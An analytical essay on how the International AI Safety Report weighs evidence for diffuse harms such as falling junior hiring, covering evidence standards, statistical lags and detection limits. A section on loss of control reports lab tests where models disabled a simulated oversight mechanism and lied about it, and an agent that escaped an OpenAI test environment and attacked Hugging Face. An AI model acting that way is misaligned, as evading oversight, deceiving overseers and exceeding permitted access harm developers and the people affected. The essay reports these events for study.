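# Evidence for diffuse societal harms in the International AI Safety Report

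## What the reports are and what they call a systemic risk

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the series, and about a hundred experts write or advise on the reports. Governments set up the series, but the writers control the text. They recommend no policies. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include changes to whole societies, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement. These changes are hard to document because they build up across millions of people and leave no single event to investigate.

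### Origin and editions

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a review of the science on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government's founding statement, required the writers to summarise the best existing research and produce no new material. This limit matters for systemic risks because the writers could point out that a harm had not been measured but could not measure it themselves.

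Three reports have followed. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the Interim Report, brought together the work of 75 experts for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), or the 2025 Report, came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, with 96 contributing experts. The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, with more than 100 experts. It is labelled the second edition because the Interim Report is not counted.

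Two shorter Key Updates came out between the two full editions. The first, dated 15 October 2025, covers capabilities and risks, and the second, dated 25 November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason for the updates in the title *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

Nothing further in the series seems to have come out between February and early December 2026. The Australian Government still counted two Key Updates on its page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its remit is wider and includes human rights, culture and child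 safety.

A writing team, with more than 30 members in 2026, drafts the text. Governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts, as do senior researchers, AI companies and civil society groups. For the 2025 Report, 30 countries sent panel members, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of countries at 29 for that year's panel; the United States is the one missing. Britain runs the secretariat, and the UK government has committed, on its page *International AI Safety Report 2025*, to running it until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

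### General-purpose AI and the three categories of risk

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is the trained mathematical core, and a system is the product that developers build around it. The 2025 Report gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and the ChatGPT app as an example of a system. It largely leaves out narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a few very similar ones. AI counts as general-purpose if it has a broad range of uses, even if it doesn't match human ability across the board. The report therefore includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many different problems in biology. The distinction is hard to apply to data, because a firm that cuts staff after "adopting AI" may have bought either kind.

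An example of malicious use is a criminal who copies the voice of somebody's relative to talk the victim into sending money. A malfunction occurs when a chatbot gives false information in response to a medical question. An example of a systemic risk is employers hiring fewer junior writers because software now does much of the drafting. Unlike in the first two cases, the writers' jobs can disappear even if the software works exactly as its maker promised and its customers mean no harm, because the damage comes from how many such customers there are.

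The 2026 Report defines systemic risks as those arising from the "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" throughout society and the economy. The 2025 Report has no definition as concise, but it also distinguishes systemic risks from the risks that the capabilities of individual models pose directly. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report each listed six systemic risks: labour market disruption, a global divide in AI research, market concentration with its single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. The 2026 Report, which has a narrower scope, lists two: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

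Systemic risk is a loose category, and privacy shows this best. The privacy risks in the 2025 Report include systems leaking sensitive training data during use, which looks like a malfunction, and people using AI to infer private facts about named individuals, which is malicious use by any ordinary reading. The report seems to class privacy as a systemic risk because the problem arises wherever people deploy AI, even though a particular violation may have a culprit or a technical cause.

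### The different meaning in EU law

Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that their use of "systemic risk" differs from that in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

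The Act ties systemic risk to the model. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly sets out when officials class a single model as having systemic risk. That classification would make little sense under the International AI Safety Report's use of the term, because a harm such as a fall in hiring is not a property of any one model.

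The gap is widest in the risks that each side puts first. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET, developers must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over AI
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The 2026 Report lists close counterparts of all four risks outside its systemic category. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

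The two meanings overlap in places. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* names disruptions of critical sectors and a chain reaction that might affect a whole city or field of activity. That is close to the 2025 Report's discussion of single points of failure. The phrase "society as a whole" in the legal definition is broad enough that a lawyer could perhaps bring job losses under it. But it would be hard to argue that a decline in junior hiring is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since very widely used ordinary models might cause it just as well.

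The difference affects what counts as evidence. For most risks on the European list, an evaluator can test a single model in a laboratory to see, say, how much it helps a novice with a dangerous procedure. The result may be a poor guide to what happens outside the laboratory, but the test does at least examine the model itself. Nobody can test a model's effect on the labour market this way. Evidence of such effects has to come from payrolls, job vacancies, classrooms and users' habits, and only after people have used the technology for a while.

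### Diffuse harm

The systemic category is difficult largely because it includes diffuse harms, which are spread so thinly, over many people or a long time, that no single case proves them.

In the cloned voice example, a father hears what he believes is his daughter, in trouble and asking for money, and transfers his savings. There is a victim, a date, a sum, a bank record, and perhaps a recording that an expert can examine. The police may never find the caller, but the father's loss is a fact whether or not anyone else in the country has ever received such a call.

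Suppose a country's marketing departments and publishers used to hire a thousand junior writers a year, then hire 950, then 900, without anyone losing a job. An applicant who would have got one of the missing posts receives the same rejection as everyone else and can't know that the post would have existed. The manager who left it vacant can truthfully cite a tight budget. The harm is visible only in the total, and only once somebody has estimated how many writers these firms would have hired without AI.

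The 2026 Report found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing. Harm to human autonomy, the other systemic risk in the Report, can be spread thinly over time as well as across people. For example, someone might check a chatbot's answers a little less carefully each month, with no single incident to report.

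"Diffuse" is not one of the reports' categories. Bengio and colleagues use the word in the 2026 Report when discussing market failures, noting that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. The thin evidence that troubles researchers therefore also removes some of the pressure on companies, which have less reason to look for victims if they hear from no identifiable ones.

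A systemic risk is not always diffuse. The 2025 Report counts as systemic the risk that a fault in a widely used AI system disrupts healthcare or finance on a broad scale, because this risk follows from wide dependence on a few models. For example, many hospitals might rely on the same model to sort incoming patients, and a flaw might disable it everywhere one morning. That harm would not be diffuse, because staff would know when it began, and investigators could list the hospitals affected and probably trace the fault.

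Diffuse harms also occur outside the systemic category. The following examples belong to types of harm that the 2025 Report places in other categories.

| Category | A harm that one case can prove | A diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A fraud with a cloned voice | A slow shift in public opinion under AI-written propaganda |
| Malfunctions | False medical advice that injures a patient | A slight bias against one group across thousands of decisions |
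| Systemic risks | The failure of a model that many hospitals use | A gradual fall in the hiring of junior writers |

The strength of the evidence depends at least as much on whether the question is about single incidents or overall frequency as on the type of harm. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that evidence of how common and how effective attempts to manipulate public opinion are was still limited, and a labour economist might have said much the same about effects on jobs. Even for fraud and other harmful fake content, the report had many accounts of incidents but no reliable statistics on frequency. It is much easier to establish that one cloned-voice fraud took place than to measure how much of it happens in a country.

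The hospital failure also has an evidence problem, but a different one, because until it happens it can only be forecast. The 2025 Report could document the dependence on a few providers, since three companies held 67% of the market for cloud computing, the rented computing power on which much AI runs. But it had no established method for modelling how a failure would spread. In the case of the junior writers, the harm may already be under way, and the difficulty is detecting it.

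### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide what to do while such questions are open, a predicament the reports call the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 Report explains that measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives, or it may be too late to prevent it. The 2026 Report keeps the dilemma and adds that early action can entrench measures that do not work. The UN panel has since adopted much the same idea. According to Xinhua's account of its release, governments cannot regulate AI well without scientific evidence, but the chance to act may have passed before that evidence becomes clear.

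The two full editions differ slightly in emphasis. The 2025 edition stresses the speed of change in AI itself. Its example is academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year and left schools almost no time to prepare. The 2026 edition puts more stress on how slowly evidence arrives and how hard it is to assess. The 2025 emphasis suits risks that arrive suddenly, but the 2026 emphasis better describes a diffuse harm, which may develop slowly and still grow faster than the evidence about it.

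The 2025 Report notes that while the evidence on a risk is incomplete, decision-makers cannot be sure whether the risk will emerge or perhaps already has. A mass failure of hospital software would leave little doubt that it had happened, but with a diffuse harm, such as one to junior hiring, doubt about whether it has already begun is normal and can last for years.

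## What it takes to show that a diffuse harm is real

Someone who says that AI is taking junior writers' jobs may mean only that software can now draft a press release. They may also mean that publishers hire fewer beginners than they would have hired without the software, which is a much bigger claim. The possible claims, roughly from weak to strong, are these:

1. AI could do this work.
2. People use AI for this work.
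3. Outcomes have changed where people use it.
4. AI caused the change.
5. The net effect on society is harmful.
6. The effect will grow.

Each claim needs evidence of its own.

### From a possible harm to a proven one

A researcher can show that AI could do a junior writer's work by listing the tasks in the job and testing the software on each. Economists do something similar for whole economies when they estimate exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or assist the tasks of an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it there. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. The estimate includes work that AI can complement as well as work it can take over, so it is not a count of jobs at risk. An exposed writer might lose her job, or she might write more and earn more.

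Evidence of adoption, meaning actual use of AI by people or firms, comes from surveys and usage records. Bengio and colleagues report that American workers' use of general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. They also report adoption by sector, ranging from 18% in Information, which in American statistics includes publishing, to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The two sets of figures can't be measuring the same thing, because no sector comes close to 46%. Neither set shows how often publishers use AI for the drafting that juniors used to do, which is the evidence required for the claim about writers, because an editor who uses a chatbot to tidy up her emails also counts as an adopter.

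A change in outcomes would be fewer jobs, lower pay or fewer openings for beginners where people use AI. One study cited in the 2026 Report found that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on an online labour platform were down 2% and writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2%. Writing is an occupation where people use AI, but the study covers only freelancers on one platform over a very short time.

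Whether AI caused such a change depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. Take again the country that used to hire a thousand junior writers a year and now hires 900. The effect of AI is not necessarily 100 posts. It is the gap between 900 and the number that employers would have hired in the same year if the technology had not existed:

effect of AI = actual hires − hires without AI

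If employers hired 900 people but would have hired 920 without AI because advertising budgets were shrinking anyway, AI removed 20 jobs. If they would have hired 1,050 because the trade was growing, AI removed 150. Nobody can observe how many people employers would have hired without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from workers or firms less exposed to AI. The estimate will be wrong if they overlook a confounder, which is another cause that moves with AI use and could produce the same change in the data. For example, a cut in advertising budgets might have fallen mainly on publishers who had also bought AI.

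Even if AI did remove 150 jobs, society might still be better off, because small charities might now get leaflets they could never have paid for and other work might expand. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which freelance demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. To estimate the net effect, a researcher would need to know what new jobs had appeared, how prices and wages had changed, and where the would-be writers had ended up. She would also have to decide how to weigh a programmer's gain against a writer's loss, which data cannot settle. The 2026 Report lists the shortage of research on new jobs among its evidence gaps, so researchers cannot yet estimate the net effect with much confidence for most occupations.

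The claim that the effect will grow is a forecast. A 2% fall in four months might be the start of a long decline or a single adjustment that is already over. According to Bengio and colleagues, economists disagree about the future partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. The forecast doesn't strictly depend on the other claims. An economist can accept that AI has had no effect on total employment so far and still expect a large one because she expects much more capable systems, and today's data can do little to disprove her forecast.

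### What the editions ask of their evidence

No edition seems to state how much evidence a claim needs before it counts as a finding. The existing rules cover the writers' conduct and the quality of sources. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles for the series, requires the writers to evaluate evidence impartially, acknowledge its limitations, and make clear where experts agree and where and why they do not. Because the field moves fast, it allows sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided they are "high-quality".

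In the Interim Report, Bengio defined a high-quality source as one that makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly and accurately with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, describes and questions its own methods, highlights their limitations, and has influenced the scientific community. The 2025 Report repeated these criteria and called them "indicators". They are sensible tests of a paper, but they don't measure how well the evidence supports a claim. A careful and candid study of 40 people could meet nearly all of them without settling the question it studied. The influence criterion also disadvantages new evidence, which has had no time to influence anyone, and most of the evidence on a subject as young as AI's effect on hiring is new.

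The introduction to the 2026 Report has no such list, and neither the introduction nor the glossary sets out a scale of confidence. Like the earlier editions, the Report puts an asterisk beside references from AI companies, which shows a source's origin but not its strength. The founding principles call for a review before each further report, but the government's page on Bengio's advisory panel and its procedures records only one update between February 2024 and July 2025, to the list of members.

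In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to be, in some cases, "more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are" given their methods. The later editions did this unevenly. The summary of the 2025 Report mostly judged whole bodies of evidence, noting for instance that there was little evidence of how widespread reliability failures were. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues weigh individual studies in places. They warn that the older experiments on whether AI helps novices with biological weapons had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants. They also note that a study of 666 people, which linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, relied on participants' self-assessments.

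The report's labour section gives the 2% fall in writing jobs without explaining how the researchers arrived at it. Its passage on evidence gaps warns that most studies use a proxy for AI use, something measured in its place because actual use is hard to measure, but it doesn't identify which of the section's studies do this.

### Two scales that were available

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has long used a graded vocabulary to describe how certain its findings are. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. When it can put a probability on a finding, it uses a second scale of phrases with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not"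 between 33% and 66%.

The UK government said the principles for Bengio's series were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but they include no scale like the IPCC's, which ties terms such as "very likely" to numerical probabilities. The 2026 Report uses some of the same terms without the numbers. In a table of cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues judge it "very likely" that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" that it contributed to the high level of online influence operations. Readers who know the IPCC's reports may take "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, which may not be what Bengio and colleagues meant.

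Evidence for a diffuse harm can be very strong, as it is for climate change. In 2013 the IPCC judged it "extremely likely", meaning at least 95%, that human influence was the main cause of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. Climate scientists had no second Earth without emissions for comparison, but they could reach this conclusion because they had long records and physical models good enough to simulate one. Economists have no model of the labour market that is nearly as reliable.

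Medicine has a stricter scheme. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, rates the certainty of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, usually starts at low. Reviewers then mark it down for any of five faults:

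- risk of bias in the studies
- results that conflict
- indirectness, where the studies concern different people or outcomes from those in the claim
- imprecision
- signs that unwelcome results went unpublished

Reviewers can rate observational evidence higher if the effect is very large, if it rises with the dose, or if the likely confounders would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

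The International AI Safety Report's claim that there are "some signs of declining demand for early-career workers" in some exposed occupations, such as writing, is a fair test. The evidence is observational, so its rating starts at low. The results don't seriously conflict, because several studies from the United States and Britain agree on the direction of the effect for young workers, and the national studies that found no effect looked at total employment. Indirectness is a serious problem, since most of the research measures exposure to AI rather than use of it. The labour section also describes no study of early-career writers, so the claim in the summary combines two separate findings, one about freelance writers of all ages and one about young workers in exposed occupations generally.

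None of the grounds for raising the rating clearly applies. A 2% fall is not a very large effect, although a steeper decline in the most exposed occupations might count as something like a dose-response relationship. A reviewer would probably rate the certainty of the evidence about young workers in exposed jobs as low, which in GRADE means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. The rating for young writers in particular would be very low. "Some signs of" is a reasonable description of low-certainty evidence, but it is generous when the certainty is very low.

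GRADE works better for drugs than for labour markets. Researchers can't randomly assign which countries have ChatGPT, so almost any finding about a diffuse harm would start with a "low" rating and stay there, and the scale would do little to separate the better findings from the worse. The IPCC's confidence scale seems the better fit because it lets authors combine payroll records, platform data and economic theory and assess how well they agree. It relies more on the authors' judgement, and governments approve the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but a stated "medium confidence" would at least have let readers compare the claim about jobs with the claims about cyberattacks and weapons.

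### Whether systemic risks were the hardest to support

Bengio and colleagues write that harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical evidence, while the evidence for risks that may arise from future capabilities comes mostly from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. On that account, the strength of the evidence depends more on a risk's age than on which of the three categories it belongs to, even though systemic risks leave no incident to investigate. The evidence gaps that the 2026 Report states for each risk mostly fit this account.

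Cyberattacks are the best-documented of these harms. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in them, and cite one developer's account of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. It is less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, and some of the increase in reported attacks may only reflect better detection. Economists have the same difficulty attributing changes in junior hiring to AI.

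For biological weapons, researchers can test the counterfactual in an experiment. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with an AI system and with, say, only the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, a recent uplift study found that AI without the relevant safeguards helped substantially, whereas earlier studies had found little or no help. In a separate test, one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

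Such experiments give clearer evidence of causation than anything in the labour section, but participants often work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, because laws and treaties restrict research on real weapons. Much of the other relevant data is classified. The 2026 Report says the main gap is the step from a demonstrated capability to an estimate of risk. It cites no attack in which AI helped someone make such a weapon.

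There was even less evidence in February 2026 for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The 2026 Report concludes that there is not enough evidence to tell whether current capabilities and tendencies would lead to a real loss of control.

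That evidence has since changed. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, classes the event as an incident with actual harm and notes that OpenAI failed to detect it for days.

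The first thematic brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, in September, was about the breach. Researchers had long warned of three things that could together cause people to lose control of an AI system: goals its makers never intended, enough skill to act on them, and an environment that lets it do so. In the UN's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about this as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

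Experts can disagree about what an incident is evidence of even when its date, victim and culprit are known. How much this breach proves depends partly on definitions. The brief defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 Report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop this attack. The cause is also in dispute. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align the model when it was a failure of oversight by a company. The UN announcement itself gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation, then raises the graver worry that current training can give agents goals of their own.

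The evidence on jobs looks fairly good compared with these cases. Economists have national employment data, and studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on the total. No comparable study could give a reassuring answer about loss of control, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable systems. The claim about jobs looks shaky partly because researchers have been able to test it.

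Labour effects are harder to establish as harms than attacks are. Data theft harms its victim whatever else AI does for security, but a vacancy that a publisher leaves unfilled may be a loss, a saving or both.

The 2026 Report's systemic category includes risks to jobs and to human autonomy. Researchers have better data on jobs than on most of the other risks, but almost none on autonomy. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, little access to records of real conversations and few long-term studies. They call the idea that small losses of individual judgement could add up to damage to institutions "highly speculative". The risk to autonomy is probably the hardest present-day risk in the Report to support with evidence, because researchers have yet to agree on what they should measure.

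### The double-standard objection

A critic could still complain that the reports accept catastrophic risks on the basis of theory but require population data for diffuse harms. The 2026 Report gives loss of control a full section, although it says that current systems cannot cause it and that some experts find the worst outcomes implausible. By contrast, the reports give little weight to a fall in junior hiring until it appears in employment records. Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the UN brief, which they think overemphasizes abstract risks of losing control and sidelines established corporate liability. Their argument concerns responsibility more than standards of proof, but they too think that speculative dangers take attention away from ordinary ones.

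The usual reply is that severity justifies the difference. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. If a disaster that would kill a billion people has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the expected toll is a million deaths, which is worth a section of a report even if the argument for it is mostly theoretical. No one can ask for population data on an event that might leave no chance to respond, whereas a decline in hiring shows up gradually, and a government that notices it late can still respond.

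This is a good reason to examine a severe risk when the evidence is thin, but not to believe the risk is real. Severity makes a given probability matter more without raising it, and the one-in-a-thousand figure still needs a basis. Diffuse harms can also be severe in total. If 50 million people each lost £200 a year, the total would be £10 billion a year, though hardly any of them would notice their own loss.

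The 2026 Report keeps to this distinction better than the objection suggests. It calls loss of control scenarios "hypothesised" and never presents one as a finding. Its labour section also includes a theoretical argument, that AI able to outperform people at nearly all tasks could push down wages and employment. No population data support that argument, and none could yet. Since the Report includes forecasts based on theory in both categories, the fair comparison is between claims about the present.

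On that comparison, the objection does apply to the table of cyber threats. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes because the work is clearly within AI's capabilities and several sources report that attackers use it. That evidence amounts to the two weakest of the six claims plus a rising trend. There is the same kind of evidence for writing, since AI can write, people use it to write, and writing jobs fell on at least one platform. Studies have also looked for changes in demand for writing after ChatGPT's release, yet in the labour section Bengio and colleagues say only that early evidence "suggests" an effect.

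Severity can't explain the difference, because phishing is not a catastrophe. Admittedly, even a tiny effect would count as having "contributed", and the same table is more cautious about data theft, describing AI's role as limited. But without a stated rule, readers can't tell whether "very likely" in one section and "suggests" in another reflect different evidence or only different authors.

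## Why economic statistics arrive late

Much of the evidence that could meet a clear standard for claims about jobs would still reach the reports late. Suppose an American publisher buys an AI writing tool in January 2025 and spends the rest of the year working out who checks the drafts and which clients will accept them. In spring 2026 three junior writers leave, and the publisher replaces only one. Its wage records for that quarter reach researchers around the end of the year. Researchers can then see that the firm has two fewer workers, but not that those workers were writers. If economists publish a paper in spring 2027, the first International AI Safety Report that could cite it would appear in February 2028 on the present calendar, three years after the publisher bought the tool.

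### Four delays

Firms take time to adopt a technology and longer to reorganise around it. Bengio and colleagues point to cost, organisational friction and the work of connecting AI to existing systems. They cite a study of AT&T, the American telephone company, which took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators with machines. AI is spreading faster than that, but from a low base. In September 2023, when the US Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

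Effects on jobs come later still, because employers can shrink their workforce more easily by leaving posts empty than by dismissing people. A publisher that loses a tenth of its writers each year needs about two years to cut their number by a fifth without dismissing anyone. Managers seem to expect such a lag. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years, but on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% in the next three.

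The agencies that produce official statistics then need time to collect and publish them. Mary Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, went through the American sources one by one for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. The quick sources turn out to be coarse, and the more detailed ones slow. For junior writers, the gaps look like this:

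| Source | How soon it appears | What it misses about junior writers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for unemployment benefit | Weekly | Graduates who have never had a job, since they cannot claim |
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | Monthly | Narrow occupations, because the sample is too small |
| Survey of job openings and hires | Monthly | Occupations altogether |
| Wage records linked to employers | Quarterly, 4–6 months late | Occupations, in most states |
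| Wages and employment by occupation | Yearly, about 6 months late | Freelancers |
| Tax data | Yearly, 1–2 years late | Recent changes |

Beech concludes that no single source can reliably show when firms are cutting jobs by not replacing people who leave. That is probably how most junior posts would disappear.

First estimates also change. In September 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that its monthly survey of employers had probably overcounted jobs that March by 911,000, or 0.6%.

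Last come the researchers and the report itself. How much time they add is easiest to see in a particular case.

### One finding from payroll to print

The 2026 Report states that employment in AI-exposed jobs in the United States has fallen for younger workers since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. One of the two studies it cites for this, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), avoided the agencies' delay by using monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider.

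The version of the paper in the Report's reference list dates from August 2025, and its payroll records end in July. The Report covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, when the newest data behind the claim was about six months old. The economists took roughly one of those months to release the paper, and the other five passed before the cut-off and then while the Report was being finished. An updated version of the paper, with records through September, is dated 13 November 2025, about two weeks before the cut-off, but the reference list still has the August version. The update puts the relative decline in employment at 16% for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

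Six months is a short delay for the labour section. The study of writing jobs on an online platform ends in spring 2023, so its newest data were nearly three years old when the Report cited the result. The Report also gives adoption figures by sector without a date. They come from a 2024 working paper about the Census Bureau's survey, and the share of American businesses reporting AI use roughly doubled between that paper and the Report.

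The 2025 Report had a similar gap. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication in January OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored far higher on tests than earlier models. Bengio was able to add a note about the results at the front because developers publish test scores when they announce a model. He had no evidence about jobs to add. He wrote that the results were relevant to possible labour market effects and that no evidence yet existed about the model's impact in the real world.

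The data in an annual report also keep getting older after publication. By early December 2026, the payroll records behind the claim about young workers were sixteen months old, and no newer edition of the report had replaced them.

### Why a national total can hide a real effect

Delay is only part of the trouble, because some effects would be invisible in national totals even if the totals came out the same day. Take a group of workers who make up 2% of employment, and suppose AI removes a tenth of their jobs:

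change in total = share of group × change within group = 2% × −10% = −0.2%

About 163 million people work in the United States, so this is a loss of about 326,000 jobs, which would be a disaster for the occupation. The Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, samples about 60,000 households, so its estimates differ a little from the true national figures. In recent years the Bureau of Labor Statistics has advised that a monthly change in the survey's total employment figure must reach roughly 600,000 to be statistically significant. Even if the whole loss happened in a single month, it would be only a little over half that size. Spread over three years, it would be about 9,000 jobs a month.

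Averaging many months reduces the sampling error, but over several years population growth, immigration and interest rates also change total employment, usually by much more than 0.2%. The employer survey is more precise, and a sudden loss of 326,000 jobs would show up in it. A gradual loss of the same size would be harder to see, because the survey doesn't record workers' occupations or ages, and the 2025 revision alone was almost three times as large as the loss.

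Looking at a group instead of the total helps only if the group is large enough. Suppose the household survey reaches 50,000 people in work. A group with 2% of employment supplies about 1,000 of them, and 900 after a 10% fall. In 19 cases out of 20, chance alone would produce a difference of no more than about 85 between two samples of this size, so a fall of 100 is just detectable. If young writers are 0.05% of employment, the sample includes only 25 of them, and chance could easily add or remove 13. More than half of the country's young writers would have to lose their jobs before the survey could show it with any confidence. These calculations treat the survey as two simple random samples, which it isn't, but a more exact method would not make a sample of 25 large enough.

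Employment totals can also stay level because people find other work. A graduate who would have written leaflets but now serves coffee counts as employed either way, so even an accurate total doesn't reflect what she has lost.

For all these reasons, a study that finds no effect does not necessarily show that there is none. Suppose two studies both estimate AI's effect on total employment at exactly zero. One has a margin of error of 0.1%, which rules out the loss in the example. The other has a margin of 2%, which is compatible with a loss ten times as large, or more than three million jobs. Both teams can truthfully say that they found no effect, so readers need the margin of error to know what size of loss each study rules out.

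The 2026 Report describes the evidence on AI and total employment inconsistently. In the main text of the labour section, Bengio and colleagues carefully write that studies from Denmark and the United States find "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment. A few pages later, in the list of updates, they write that the same research found that AI "had no effect on aggregate employment". The summary at the front uses the second wording too. None of these passages gives a margin of error or the smallest effect the studies could have detected. A minister who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that studies have shown total employment to be unharmed.

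National figures are still enough to rule out an employment collapse so far. If AI had destroyed one American job in twenty, about eight million people would have had to find new jobs or go without work, and the loss would almost certainly have shown up in the household survey. But the totals can't rule out the kind of harm the Report suggests, which is confined to young people in a few occupations.

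### The productivity J-curve

Even a very useful technology might not show up in economic statistics for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the payroll study, worked with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson to develop one explanation, the "productivity J-curve". They argue that measured productivity first dips while firms invest in reorganising, and rises later.

Suppose a publisher's 100 staff produce 1,000 leaflets a month, or ten each. The publisher then moves ten of them off leaflets to retrain colleagues, tidy the archive and design new procedures around AI. The remaining 90 still produce ten each, but measured productivity falls to nine because the 900 leaflets are divided among all 100 staff. Statisticians count the ten people's hours as an input but count little of the valuable work they do as output. When that work is finished, the 100 staff produce 1,200 leaflets a month, or twelve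 each. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Computers are a partial precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Employment figures could lag too, because reorganising takes staff. A firm might keep people on, or even hire, while it prepares to need fewer.

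People can use the J-curve to excuse any absence of results. If productivity falls, they can say that firms are investing; if it stays flat, that it is too early to tell; and if it rises, that the investment has paid off. But a technology that was of little use to most firms would produce the same flat figures in its early years. People who predict mass unemployment can likewise always say that the job losses are still to come.

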